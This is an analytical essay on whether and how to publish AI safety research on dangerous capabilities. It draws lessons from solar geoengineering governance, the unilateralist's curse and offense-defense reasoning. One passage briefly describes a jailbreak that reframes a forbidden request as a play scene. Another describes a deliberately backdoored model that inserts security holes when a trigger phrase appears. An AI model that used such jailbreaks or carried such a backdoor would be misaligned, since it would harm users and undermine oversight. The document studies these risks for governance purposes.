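# Publishing AI safety research on dangerous capabilities: what solar geoengineering research can teach

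## Two fields in which the research itself can be a risk

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Some of their results could also help people who want to cause harm. For example, if a team finds a way to get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, the developer could use the finding to fix the flaw, but others could use it to misuse the chatbot. The team has to decide whether to publish, how much detail to include, and whom to tell first.

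Scientists who study solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of a little sunlight away from Earth to cool it, have argued over a similar problem since 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an essay in favour of research on the idea. Studying how to cool the planet could make it more likely that somebody tries it, or that governments do less to cut emissions. The field now has principles, review committees and a history of cancelled experiments, but some companies have gone ahead without such principles or review. The risks of the two kinds of research differ in several respects, which limits how much AI researchers can learn from this record.

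### Cooling the planet on purpose

The most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), copies the cooling effect of large volcanic eruptions. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, it sent sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 8 km up near the poles and 20 km up in the tropics. The gas turned into sulphate particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, which scattered sunlight back to space and cooled the Earth's surface. Crutzen's *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006) puts the sulphur injected at about 10 million tonnes and the average cooling in the following year at about 0.5 °C. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a policy briefing from Britain's national academy of sciences, gives lower figures of about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, half of which by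 weight is sulphur, and a peak cooling of around 0.3 °C. An account on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, gives nearly 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide, which fits Crutzen's figure.

The method is efficient because particles stay in the stratosphere for one to two years, compared with about a week in the lower air, so a few per cent of the sulphur that people already emit would produce a similar cooling. Crutzen used the eruption to estimate how much sulphur would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. Six months after the eruption, about 6 million tonnes of sulphur were still aloft, with a cooling effect of 4.5 watts per square metre, or 0.75 watts for each million tonnes. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, so offsetting it would take 5.3 million tonnes in the stratosphere (4 divided by 0.75), which somebody would have to keep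 replenishing.

A volcano is an imperfect guide to sulphur injection, since the effect of a single eruption fades before the oceans have had time to respond, while an injection programme might run for many decades. The summary edition of the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* estimates that a lasting 1 °C of cooling would require roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as the Pinatubo eruption released.

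Marine cloud brightening would spray fine sea-salt particles into low clouds over the ocean, giving them more and smaller droplets so that they reflect more light. Ship exhaust already does something similar accidentally, leaving bright tracks in the clouds. But scientists understand the effect much less well than the effect of SAI, and in some conditions the spray could darken a cloud instead.

Neither method removes carbon dioxide. If a large programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within one to two decades, and a programme in only one hemisphere could shift tropical rainfall far from the release site. These dangers come from using the methods, whereas the research has put very little into the air. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) mentions an experiment with roughly 1 kilogram of aerosol, far less than a plane flight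 emits. Outdoor experiments, meaning tests that release material or equipment into the open environment, have still provoked strong controversy because they raise the same questions as any move towards deployment. People fear that others may act differently because the research exists, for example by deploying the methods or by doing less to cut emissions.

### The AI research at issue

Dangerous-capability tests check whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. For example, testers might have a model attack a practice computer network and record how far it gets. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, uses cyberattacks as its example of an ability that may be an unacceptable risk. It points out that regulations and companies' own commitments already require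 risk assessment, so the tests will continue. It also notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

Adversarial testers attack the safeguards that developers put around a model. For example, a tester might get an answer to a forbidden request by rewriting the request as a scene in a play. A prompt that defeats a model's refusals is called a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports how well eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, resist jailbreaks. It gives each system an overall grade, but MLCommons withheld each system's results for particular hazards because it could not give margins of error for them. Testers may therefore withhold results because they doubt that the results are accurate, as well as because publishing them could be dangerous.

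Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave, much as medical researchers give laboratory mice a disease. A team might train a model to write secure code unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security hole. The team can then test whether ordinary safety training removes this behavior. Readers of a paper on the experiment can use it to detect the flaw or to create it.

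AI systems can also find flaws in software and in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. A model that reads the code of a popular web server may find a mistake that lets an outsider take over a machine running it. The weakness is then in somebody else's product, and the people at risk may never have used an AI system.

Some of this work produces a dangerous-capability finding, which shows only that a system can do something harmful. Other work produces an attack method, a way to make an AI system, or software and defences tested with AI, fail in a way an adversary could exploit. Anyone who can reach the target may be able to use an attack method the day it is published, at almost no cost. Little in the geoengineering literature can be used so readily. A reader of Crutzen's essay who wants to cool the planet still needs equipment and infrastructure that might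 take a decade or more to develop, according to estimates that the Royal Society cites.

### Information hazard and moral hazard

An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts these risks partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that was already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

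In this scheme, Crutzen's essay carried mainly an attention hazard, since others had proposed the method decades earlier. A working jailbreak prompt is a data hazard. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A researcher who withholds the prompt keeps back the data but still spreads the idea that the safeguard fails, and some readers will look for a way past it. Concealment can also backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is worth having. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

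Moral hazard is the worry that a possible remedy, or research on one, weakens the effort to prevent the problem. In geoengineering, the fear is that the prospect of artificial cooling reduces the pressure to cut emissions, and Crutzen insisted that nobody should use it "to justify inadequate climate policies". Something similar could happen in AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result comes from a model, and AI companies may or may not behave this way.

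### Publishing less than everything

Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing after an agreed delay. A version of it is taking shape for AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that outside evaluators show the developer their full findings before publication, as the evaluation organisation METR did in its pilot assessments. The two sides can negotiate how much the public then learns. At one extreme, the public is not even told that an assessment took place. A contract could also let the developer block the findings but still allow the evaluators to disclose the purpose and dates of their work.

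All of this assumes that someone can fix the problem. A web server has maintainers and a chatbot has a developer, although the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Nobody has that role for the atmosphere, so geoengineering researchers have had no one to tell before publishing, and their field has no tested version of this practice.

Managed access means publishing the main result while giving sensitive details only to vetted people. The closest detailed scheme covers what companies could share with outside testers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides this information into training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations, and sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure for each. Fuller disclosure helps testers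 interpret their results but increases the security risk.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as sensitive. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert in the subject. Each time the committee restricted something, a public log would record the categories of material withheld, when the committee would review the decision, and who had signed it. The proposal addresses a weakness of managed access, which is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether details are withheld because they are dangerous or because they are embarrassing.

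### The Oxford Principles

Geoengineering researchers started from a presumption of openness. In December 2009 five British researchers sent a short memorandum to a committee of the House of Commons. There Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues (2009), in *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research*, set out what others soon called the Oxford Principles:

1. Regulation of geoengineering as a public good. Private firms may take part, but public bodies regulate the techniques in the public interest.
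2. Public participation in decisions. Researchers notify, consult and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people whom their research affects.
3. Disclosure of research and open publication of results. Researchers reveal their plans completely and publish everything they find, negative results included.
4. Independent assessment of impacts. A body separate from the researchers examines the environmental and social effects, including the risk of lock-in to one technology or to vested interests.
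5. Governance before deployment. Nobody decides on deployment until robust governance structures are in place.

The principles are voluntary and deliberately abstract. *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013), a later defence of them, draws a partial analogy with the Belmont Principles for medical research on human subjects. The US government never formally endorsed the Belmont Principles, but the boards that approve such research use them as a reference point. According to the paper, what matters is that researchers can give a coherent account of how they interpreted and followed the principles in their own project.

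The third principle is the awkward one for AI because it makes no exception for dangerous results. Its origin helps explain why. REF's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*, a case study in Britain's national assessment of university research, reports that the principle drew on work about drug companies' tendency to leave negative clinical trials unpublished. The concern was that researchers would conceal their results, and open publication does nothing to stop readers from misusing them. AI has both problems, because a company has reasons to withhold a test that makes its product look bad, and publishing the same test in full may show an attacker what to do.

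### Four questions common to both fields

The two fields differ most visibly on disclosure, but three other questions come up in both. One is whom to consult. Rayner and colleagues base the second principle on the idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, and they concede that this leaves open what counts as being affected. If offending someone's moral beliefs is enough, the group to consult may grow too large to manage. Researchers testing SAI can at least consult the people who live near the launch site, whereas the people a jailbreak might harm do not live in one place or know that they are the ones at risk.

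The two fields also differ in how easily someone can stop an experiment, and at what point. Some proposals for geoengineering use a stage gate, a point at which a project must meet set criteria before an independent panel lets it continue. This suits research that moves in visible steps from computer model to laboratory to open air. Stage gates are harder to apply to AI research, where many experiments need only a computer and access to a model, and researchers may not know that a result is dangerous until they see it.

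The last question is how to deal with unilateral action, in which one state, company or person decides alone to do something that affects everyone. Rayner and colleagues raised the possibility that, if the low cost estimates for SAI are right, a single country or even an individual tired of climate negotiations could deploy it. In AI, unilateral action can be as simple as posting a file. If one researcher publishes an attack method, it becomes public even if others found it earlier and chose to withhold it.

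### What a precedent can do

Writers on AI governance often draw on older technologies, especially nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so. Critics say the technologies being compared are too different. Hatz answers that only one use of a precedent, transferring a policy directly, requires close similarity. A precedent can also supply concepts, widen the range of proposals people take seriously, or serve as a warning.

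The AI field has taken from the nuclear case the idea of controlling a scarce physical input. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues treat advanced computer chips somewhat as arms controllers treat uranium. They acknowledge two limits to the comparison. Chips will be harder for inspectors to detect because they are not radioactive, and nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to the release of a trained model that anyone can copy.

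Several of the warnings concern secrecy. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their work on fission quiet, but Grace judged that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Ord pointed to the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project and argued that even that level of security would leave rival AI teams close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe added that secrecy can damage deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that cooperation needs. These are reasons to doubt that withholding research works for long. They apply less to a delay of a few weeks while a developer repairs a flaw, because the secret doesn't need to last.

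Hatz is right that a historical case can serve as a warning without closely resembling AI, but the two must still have something in common. On one reading, the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. That failure is a warning for AI negotiators whose proposal would lock in one country's lead, but has little relevance to others. Similarly, a norm that worked in geoengineering can work in AI only if the fact that made it work also holds there. This report calls that fact the transfer condition. For instance, a review panel can stop a balloon flight only if the balloon stays on the ground until the panel has decided. The AI equivalent would be an experiment that cannot start, or a paper that cannot appear, without the panel's consent. Other similarities between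 the two technologies hardly matter to that norm.

Hatz also lists the limits that scholars see in the nuclear comparison. Software is intangible, AI progresses fast, private firms lead it, and inspectors would struggle to verify what anyone is doing. Nuclear history is also a single case that cannot be rerun. Most of these limits also apply to comparing AI with geoengineering, because particles and aircraft are physical and geoengineering research has moved slowly. Talati makes the comparison in the other direction, citing AI as a technology that developed faster than its governance, and sees a short period in which geoengineering might avoid the same course. Geoengineering is also limited as a precedent because nobody has yet used it at a scale that would change the climate. Its norms have been applied only to computer models, small experiments and a few start-ups, never to a government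 determined to go ahead.

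## What theory says about publishing and acting alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create a strain of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the details could help somebody build a weapon, or help others prepare defences against one. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and makes the discovery public by mentioning it at a conference. In another example, twenty countries are each able to cool the planet with sulphates, and one goes ahead although the other nineteen decide against it.

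In these stories, the most optimistic member of a group decides for everybody, even if nobody is selfish or reckless. The larger the group, the more its most optimistic member is likely to overrate the idea. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

### The arithmetic of the curse

Suppose that N people can each carry out an act that would do more harm than good. Each estimates its value independently and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each has probability p of wrongly judging the act worthwhile, they all hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

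If five people are each independently wrong one time in ten, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With twenty people it is 88%. A majority vote of the five would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time, because at least three of them would have to be wrong at once. The chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2, or 0.81%, and the chances for four and five add slightly to this.

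The value of p depends on how bad the act is. In the model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of that error, p is about 16%, and with four people the act is about as likely to happen as not. A plainly disastrous act has a much smaller p. The curse therefore matters most for acts that are moderately harmful or hard to judge, which include much contested research.

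The table gives the chance that an act goes ahead when five people decide independently under different rules.

| Rule | Harmful act, each person wrong 10% of the time | Good act, each wrong 10% of the time | Good act, each wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can go ahead | 41% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 99% | 32% |
| Anyone can block | under 0.01% | 59% | 1% |

When the act is good and people judge fairly well, lone action does no damage, because somebody will act even if one or two others are too cautious. The last column is a problem for anybody who wants researchers to defer to the group, because a vote will usually reject a good idea if most people fail to see its merit. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access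 would presumably have disapproved. They concede that lone action may have done more good than harm over history, a concession that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses against them. They answer that people remember the successes better, and that earlier societies suppressed dissent so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. Modern science rewards originality and being first, so it may no longer need that counterweight.

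A veto produces the same problem in reverse. If any of five people can block a useful project, and each independently makes the mistake of objecting one time in ten, the project fails 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point to the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution. A developer with a contractual right to block publication of an evaluator's findings has a similar power. Blocking one project can also discourage others. In *Geoengineering Tensions*, Currie argues that when a British team cancelled a plan to spray a little water from a tethered balloon, other scientists and funders could conclude that the whole subject was a poor choice for a career.

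All these figures are for researchers whose errors are independent, but real researchers read the same papers and pick up the same assumptions. If the errors of all five were perfectly correlated, the group would behave like one person, and the harmful act would go ahead 10% of the time under every rule in the table. Correlation makes lone action less dangerous but also makes voting less useful, so polling a field whose members all learned from the same few people offers little protection.

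### Ways to lift it

The obvious remedy is for the five to pool their evidence, which may lead them to agree. If they can't talk, each can allow for the curse by asking how good the act would look if everyone else had judged it harmful. Under the simplest assumptions, each of two people should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half a standard deviation of the error in that estimate, and each of four people only if it exceeds a full one. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to a law, a custom or a vote while continuing to disagree, or "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines the following February.

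Deciding who should vote is harder. Limiting the vote to those able to act excludes people who never developed the means because they thought the act was a bad idea, as well as nearly everyone the act would affect. A country that votes but intends to act whatever the result also gets a say in what the others do without giving up anything itself.

Existing institutions often guard against the unilateralist's curse without anyone thinking about it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a chemist whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should probably pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong expects the curse to matter for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he thought future AI would be all three. His drug example also suggests why an outdoor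 experiment is easier to govern than a paper. Many steps separate a small release of particles from a cooled planet, and somebody can object at each, whereas a working attack method may be usable as soon as it is published.

### The free driver

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants the same thing and that some people misjudge how to get it. But countries choosing a temperature for the Earth may want different things, even if none of them misjudges anything. Weitzman (2015) models this case in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. Emission cuts suffer from free riding, where too little gets done because cuts are expensive and each country would rather leave them to others. SAI has the opposite problem. He estimates that it would cost roughly $8 billion a year, which is cheap enough that too much may get done.

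In the model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling, adding more costs nothing, and no country can undo what another has added. The country that wants the most cooling, which Weitzman calls the free driver, therefore sets the level for all. Suppose five equally populous countries want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 °C of cooling. All five get 1.5 °C, which is more than four of them want.

Weitzman proposes that countries vote on how much to cool. He assumes that too much cooling hurts a country three times as much as an equal shortfall. He then proves that total harm is lowest when any increase in cooling needs three quarters of the votes and any decrease needs only one quarter. In the example, four of the five countries would approve a move from 0 to 0.2 °C. Only three would approve going on to 0.5 °C, and 60% is not enough. One country would vote to return to zero, but 20% is less than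 the quarter needed. The level settles at 0.2 °C, where the total harm is about a fifth of what it is at 1.5 °C. If too much and too little cooling hurt equally, the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote.

The proof assumes that every country weighs excess against shortfall in the same proportion, and Weitzman admits that he chose the ratio of three to one somewhat arbitrarily. He also has no good answer to why a powerful country would join. One advantage he points out over climate treaties is that voters don't first have to settle who pays. His diagnosis of the problem is more useful than the voting assembly he proposes. Sharing evidence can correct a mistaken estimate, but it doesn't help when a country or company understands the evidence and wants something else.

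### Whether publication has the same structure

Publication closely resembles both models, since one release is enough and nobody can take it back. It fits Weitzman's assumption of irreversibility better than sulphate cooling does, because a free driver has to keep replenishing the particles, whereas a file posted online needs no upkeep. The half of his voting rule that lets a quarter of the voters lower the level is therefore useless for published information, so any control has to come before release.

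Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb works, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy was feeding the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. One small magazine thus ended a secret that had depended on all four governments staying silent.

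Publication also has complications that sulphate cooling lacks. A researcher who consults colleagues about a dangerous finding has to tell them something about it, and each person told could release it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how a majority would vote when a real vote is impractical, though people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. The researcher may also not know how many other teams have the same result. Teams can also publish different amounts of detail. One may announce that a safeguard fails, another may describe the general technique, and a third may post working code. If all three have the code, the team that favours the most detail determines how much becomes public, much like Weitzman's free driver.

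Neither model explains why a release would be harmful. The model of the curse represents the whole effect of an act as one number, positive or negative. For a publication, that number depends on who reads the publication and what they can do next.

### When publishing helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, break that number into parts. The first is what attackers would know if the researchers stayed silent. Publication helps attackers little if they already have the method or will soon find it themselves. The next is how well attackers and defenders can each understand the result and use it. Publication adds most to the danger from attackers who are skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a fix exists, whether publication brings more people to work on one, and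 whether the fix reaches everyone at risk.

Software flaws often do well on this test. A vendor can usually write a patch and send it to most affected machines, which is a large part of why computer security researchers came to favour disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against adopting the same conclusion where those conditions don't hold. One of their examples is voice cloning, which lets a fraudster phone an employee in the boss's voice. The weakness is partly people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no company can patch, so each organisation has to change how it checks instructions.

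One example from geoengineering is the estimate behind Weitzman's figure, that modified high-altitude aircraft could offset this century's projected warming for about $8 billion a year. The "attacker" here is a government that wants to cool the planet without consent. It could commission the same study from its own engineers, so publication saves it some months and perhaps draws its attention to the idea. It would still need a fleet and years of work. Other governments have no equivalent of a software patch, but they can use the same paper to work out who could afford such a programme, and they can spend those years negotiating or applying pressure. Publishing this result looks clearly better than hiding it.

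If a jailbreak that works on many chatbots is simple, someone else may well find it within weeks, because many people look for jailbreaks. They are less likely to soon find one that took a specialist team months. Once the wording is public, using it takes no skill, so the middle range of attackers grows to include almost anyone. If a chatbot runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can often fix it for every user by changing a filter or retraining the model. Publishing after a short delay is then reasonable, provided the fix stops the technique and not merely the published wording. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable, so publishing the exact prompt helps attackers more than defenders, although a general warning could still help organisations decide which model to use.

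### The case for delaying research

Perhaps doing the research can also be a mistake, not just publishing it. In *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, Halstead (2018) tentatively argued for research focused on security, while judging that others had overstated the risk of a country acting alone. He later changed his mind and argued for delaying solar geoengineering research for at least a few decades.

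The later argument starts from the politics of SAI, which would affect the weather nearly everywhere and which countries would blame for floods and droughts whether or not it caused them. Halstead therefore expects that no programme could survive without the agreement of all the major powers, and that they would agree only when warming had become severe for everyone, at perhaps 4 °C. Even on the highest emissions scenario, that would take about 50 years. Research in the meantime could weaken efforts to cut emissions or lead to the discovery of a weapon. The physicist David Keith has discussed a type of engineered particle that might stay aloft far longer than sulphate, and so could in principle bring on an ice age if somebody kept releasing it. Halstead doubts that this particle would work as a doomsday device but worries about what else researchers might find. Researchers who started around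 mid-century would still have at least 20 years to prepare, so on this view waiting would do almost no harm.

Critics disputed nearly every step of the argument. Some replied that the basic method is already public, so further research mainly reduces uncertainty about its effects. Halstead answered that continued discussion still draws attention to the method. Others thought a weather weapon implausible because it would be slow, visible, and harmful to its user. Halstead agreed that the risk was small but saw no reason to take it without some benefit. Fear of such a weapon may matter even if the weapon never works, because governments can act on that fear. The political scientist Danielle Young told Land and Climate Review that officials and militaries are more likely than scientists to think about solar geoengineering in terms of weapons and power struggles.

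The most damaging reply, which concerns the 4 °C threshold, is that a country facing famine might not wait for its rivals to consent. If it acted in 2045, the world would have forgone decades of study. *A modest defense of scientific research into geoengineering strategies* (Winsberg 2020) defends publicly supported research on this basis. Winsberg thinks it quite likely that some country will eventually try SAI alone, almost regardless of what researchers find, and that it would probably do so badly. He and Halstead disagree about research largely because they disagree about how likely a country is to act alone. Which countries could deploy SAI depends on more than the price of aircraft.

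Winsberg starts from the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who interprets it correctly. Opponents of research therefore need to show that an exception applies. For example, doing the research may have side effects, such as encouraging rivals, or the people who act on the results may misread them. Winsberg takes the danger of misreading seriously, citing research on low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Significant toxic effects were found in 90% of the government-funded studies and none of the industry-funded ones. But he thinks public research is the best protection because it creates shared standards that make biased work easier to spot.

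Winsberg also expects research to help countries reach agreements. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on seismology, which helped make treaties on nuclear testing possible. The philosopher Megan Blomfield argues instead that countries should agree on rules first, while they still don't know whether they would be winners or losers from SAI. Winsberg replies that some countries already have a good idea which they would be. The United States and Saudi Arabia, both likely winners in his view, blocked a Swiss-led attempt in 2019 to raise the subject at the UN Environment Assembly. In response to the fear that research inevitably leads to use, he notes that drug companies abandon most of the compounds they study, and that Brazil and South Africa gave up their nuclear weapons programmes.

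Winsberg has the stronger argument, though the seismology example is a single favourable case. Halstead's plan works only if nearly everyone waits. If the cautious researchers stop and the enthusiasts carry on, the enthusiasts will produce most of the evidence, which is another form of the curse. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* similarly warns that blocking research could increase the risks of solar geoengineering.

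Neither side's argument fully applies to AI. When a critic raised the comparison, Halstead answered that advanced AI might arrive within 20 years, so nobody could assume there were decades to spare, and that the downsides of AI safety research seemed minimal. His point about time is strong, but his point about downsides overlooks attack methods. Good's theorem doesn't show that publishing is better either, because it concerns a person who learns something and then decides, while a published jailbreak also informs people who want the opposite of what its discoverer wants. An AI team can accept Winsberg's whole case for doing the research and still have good reason to keep a jailbreak prompt private.

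### The missing numbers

The formula for the curse requires a separate estimate of p, the chance that each person misjudges the decision. If each of the five people is wrong 1% of the time instead of 10%, the chance that somebody acts falls from 41% to 5%, and a cumbersome approval system may not be worth the trouble. Nobody knows how often AI researchers or climate scientists misjudge a decision to publish. To measure this, people would have to agree, years later, on which papers had done harm. N, the number of people who could act, is just as hard to estimate, because a team that finds a dangerous result and keeps quiet leaves no record.

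Weitzman's model depends on how much cooling each country wants, but governments have had little reason to work this out, let alone announce it. The disasters that dominate Halstead's argument are even harder to quantify. *A Fate Worse Than Warming* (2021), a study of SAI and global catastrophe, found that research on SAI lacked analyses of extreme outcomes. Any probability given for an accidental ice age, or for the discovery of a weather weapon, would be little more than a guess.

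The quantities in Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis are easier to measure, at least after the fact. A developer can record when it learned of a jailbreak, when its fix reached users, and whether anyone else found the same method in between.

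## The publication record: from an avoided subject to open debate

Crutzen published his essay on solar geoengineering in 2006, and we can now examine twenty years of consequences from that decision. Few climate scientists had written about the subject before then. When David Keith published one of the first rigorous reviews of it in 1992, "almost no one cared", according to MIT Technology Review. Many researchers felt that serious discussion would draw attention away from cutting emissions.

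### What Crutzen published

Crutzen started from the problem that cleaning the air would warm the planet further. Burning fossil fuels releases sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that harm people's health but also reflect sunlight, offsetting part of the warming from greenhouse gases. *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* cites an estimate that particle pollution causes more than 500,000 premature deaths a year, so governments had good reason to remove it. Crutzen suggested replacing the lost cooling with a much smaller amount of sulphur in the stratosphere. He calculated that one to two million tonnes a year would be enough, at a cost of $25 billion to $50 billion.

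Crutzen wrote that balloons or artillery guns could carry the sulphur up, and that releasing it where tropical air rises into the stratosphere would keep it aloft longer. Soot would need only 1.7% of the mass, because it would work like a mild nuclear winter. He asked for computer models first and then, depending on the results, small tests in the atmosphere. He argued that research on the method "should not be tabooed", since governments had done so little about emissions. He would have preferred emission cuts deep enough to make the method unnecessary, but called that hope "a pious wish". He also warned against using the idea to excuse weak climate policy.

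The journal, *Climatic Change*, unusually printed the essay together with commentaries by other scientists. *Geo-engineering in vogue…* (Gavin, 2006), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, gives the reason: people who don't want to cut emissions often seize on such ideas, whatever their merit. The post appeared in June, two months before the essay, because *The New York Times* had already run the story. The public could therefore hear about the essay before the commentaries were published.

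Mark Lawrence, an atmospheric scientist, wrote one of the six commentaries. In SRM360's *Different Takes*, a set of recollections for the essay's twentieth anniversary, he describes all six as critical. At least two of them nevertheless supported research. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wanted scientists to pursue theory and computer modelling as freely as they would for any other scientific problem. He wanted implementation to be considered separately and to have oversight.

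MacCracken (2006), in *Geoengineering*, also called research prudent, but only after listing many problems. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that offsetting one year's emissions would take about 200 years of particle injections. The particles would also scatter sunlight, reducing the output of solar plants that need a direct beam. After the 1982 eruption of El Chichón, total sunlight at a test plant in Barstow, California, fell by about 2%, but the plant's power production fell by about 25%. A 1978 treaty against hostile changes to the environment might also forbid the method, in which case research spending could look premature.

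Printing objections beside a geoengineering idea helps keep readers from mistaking it for an easy alternative to emission cuts, but only if they read the objections and care about them. The same format would not make a jailbreak prompt safer, because an attacker can copy the prompt and skip the commentary.

### Counting the papers

The number of papers rose steeply, although the RealClimate post had predicted that the proposals would not gain much traction. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports one or two papers a year before 2006 and more than 50 a year by 2009. His colleague Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reports a rise of more than twentyfold in two years, citing a count by Oldham and colleagues. Ben Kravitz, a climate modeller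 who entered the field in 2007, told SRM360 that he read every paper ever published on geoengineering in a couple of days.

The starting figure of one or two papers can't be right for every year, at least if it covers all of geoengineering. *Climatic Change* printed at least four papers on the subject in one volume in 1996. In 2000, modellers at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory published a simulation of slightly dimmed sunlight. Journals accepted such work, so the taboo probably had more to do with what researchers chose to study and what funders would pay for. The rise after 2006 was still large, even if the exact multiple is doubtful.

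The AI Impacts case study also mistakenly calls Crutzen an editor of the journal, which it misnames *Climate Change*, and Korzekwa repeats that an editor broke the taboo. The mistake may come from the heading on Crutzen's paper, "An Editorial Essay", but that describes a type of article, and MacCracken's reply has a similar heading, "An Editorial Comment". None of the five experts who looked back on the essay for SRM360 mentions an editorship. The mistake affects the case study's lesson because an editor can help decide what a journal accepts. If Crutzen was only an author, he had to persuade the journal's editors, and he broke the taboo through his reputation.

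Paul Crutzen had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the ozone layer. Fahy (2023), in *The Laureate as Public Intellectual*, traces how he had already shaped debates on ozone loss and nuclear winter by writing for journals read well beyond his specialty. The climatologist Stephen Schneider said of Crutzen's geoengineering essay that "the messenger was the message", according to UC San Diego's *Geoengineering Plans Must Account for Ecosystem Impacts*.

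### Whether the essay started the debate

Ina Möller, a political scientist at Wageningen University, doubts that one essay had so much influence. She told SRM360 that official bodies had discussed the idea since 1965, when scientists advising the US president suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency considered stratospheric sulphur and found it too uncertain. The National Academy of Sciences devoted a section of a 1992 report to geoengineering. MacCracken adds that the Bush administration's first plan for climate technology in 2001 included the subject, and that officials held a meeting and drafted a report.

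Möller follows the historian James Fleming in dating the new wave of interest to 2003 and 2004, when the US National Research Council, the US Defense Department and Britain's Tyndall Centre were organising workshops and reports. Two later events fit this account. UCAR's *getting serious about geoengineering* notes that the climate scientist Tom Wigley published a paper on stratospheric sulphur in *Science* in September 2006. That was a month after Crutzen's essay, so Wigley had almost certainly begun work before it appeared, though he may have known it was coming. NASA's *Managing Solar Radiation* records an expert workshop that NASA and the Carnegie Institution held that November.

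Others give Crutzen more of the credit. *Reflecting upon 10 Years of Geoengineering Research*, which introduces a special issue for the essay's tenth anniversary, attributes the surge in interest directly to his intervention. Crutzen himself claimed less, writing with Lawrence in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering…* (2016) that the essay and its commentaries "contributed to" breaking a taboo that people perceived at the time. Ten years after the essay, Lawrence still left for the future the question of whether breaking it had been wise.

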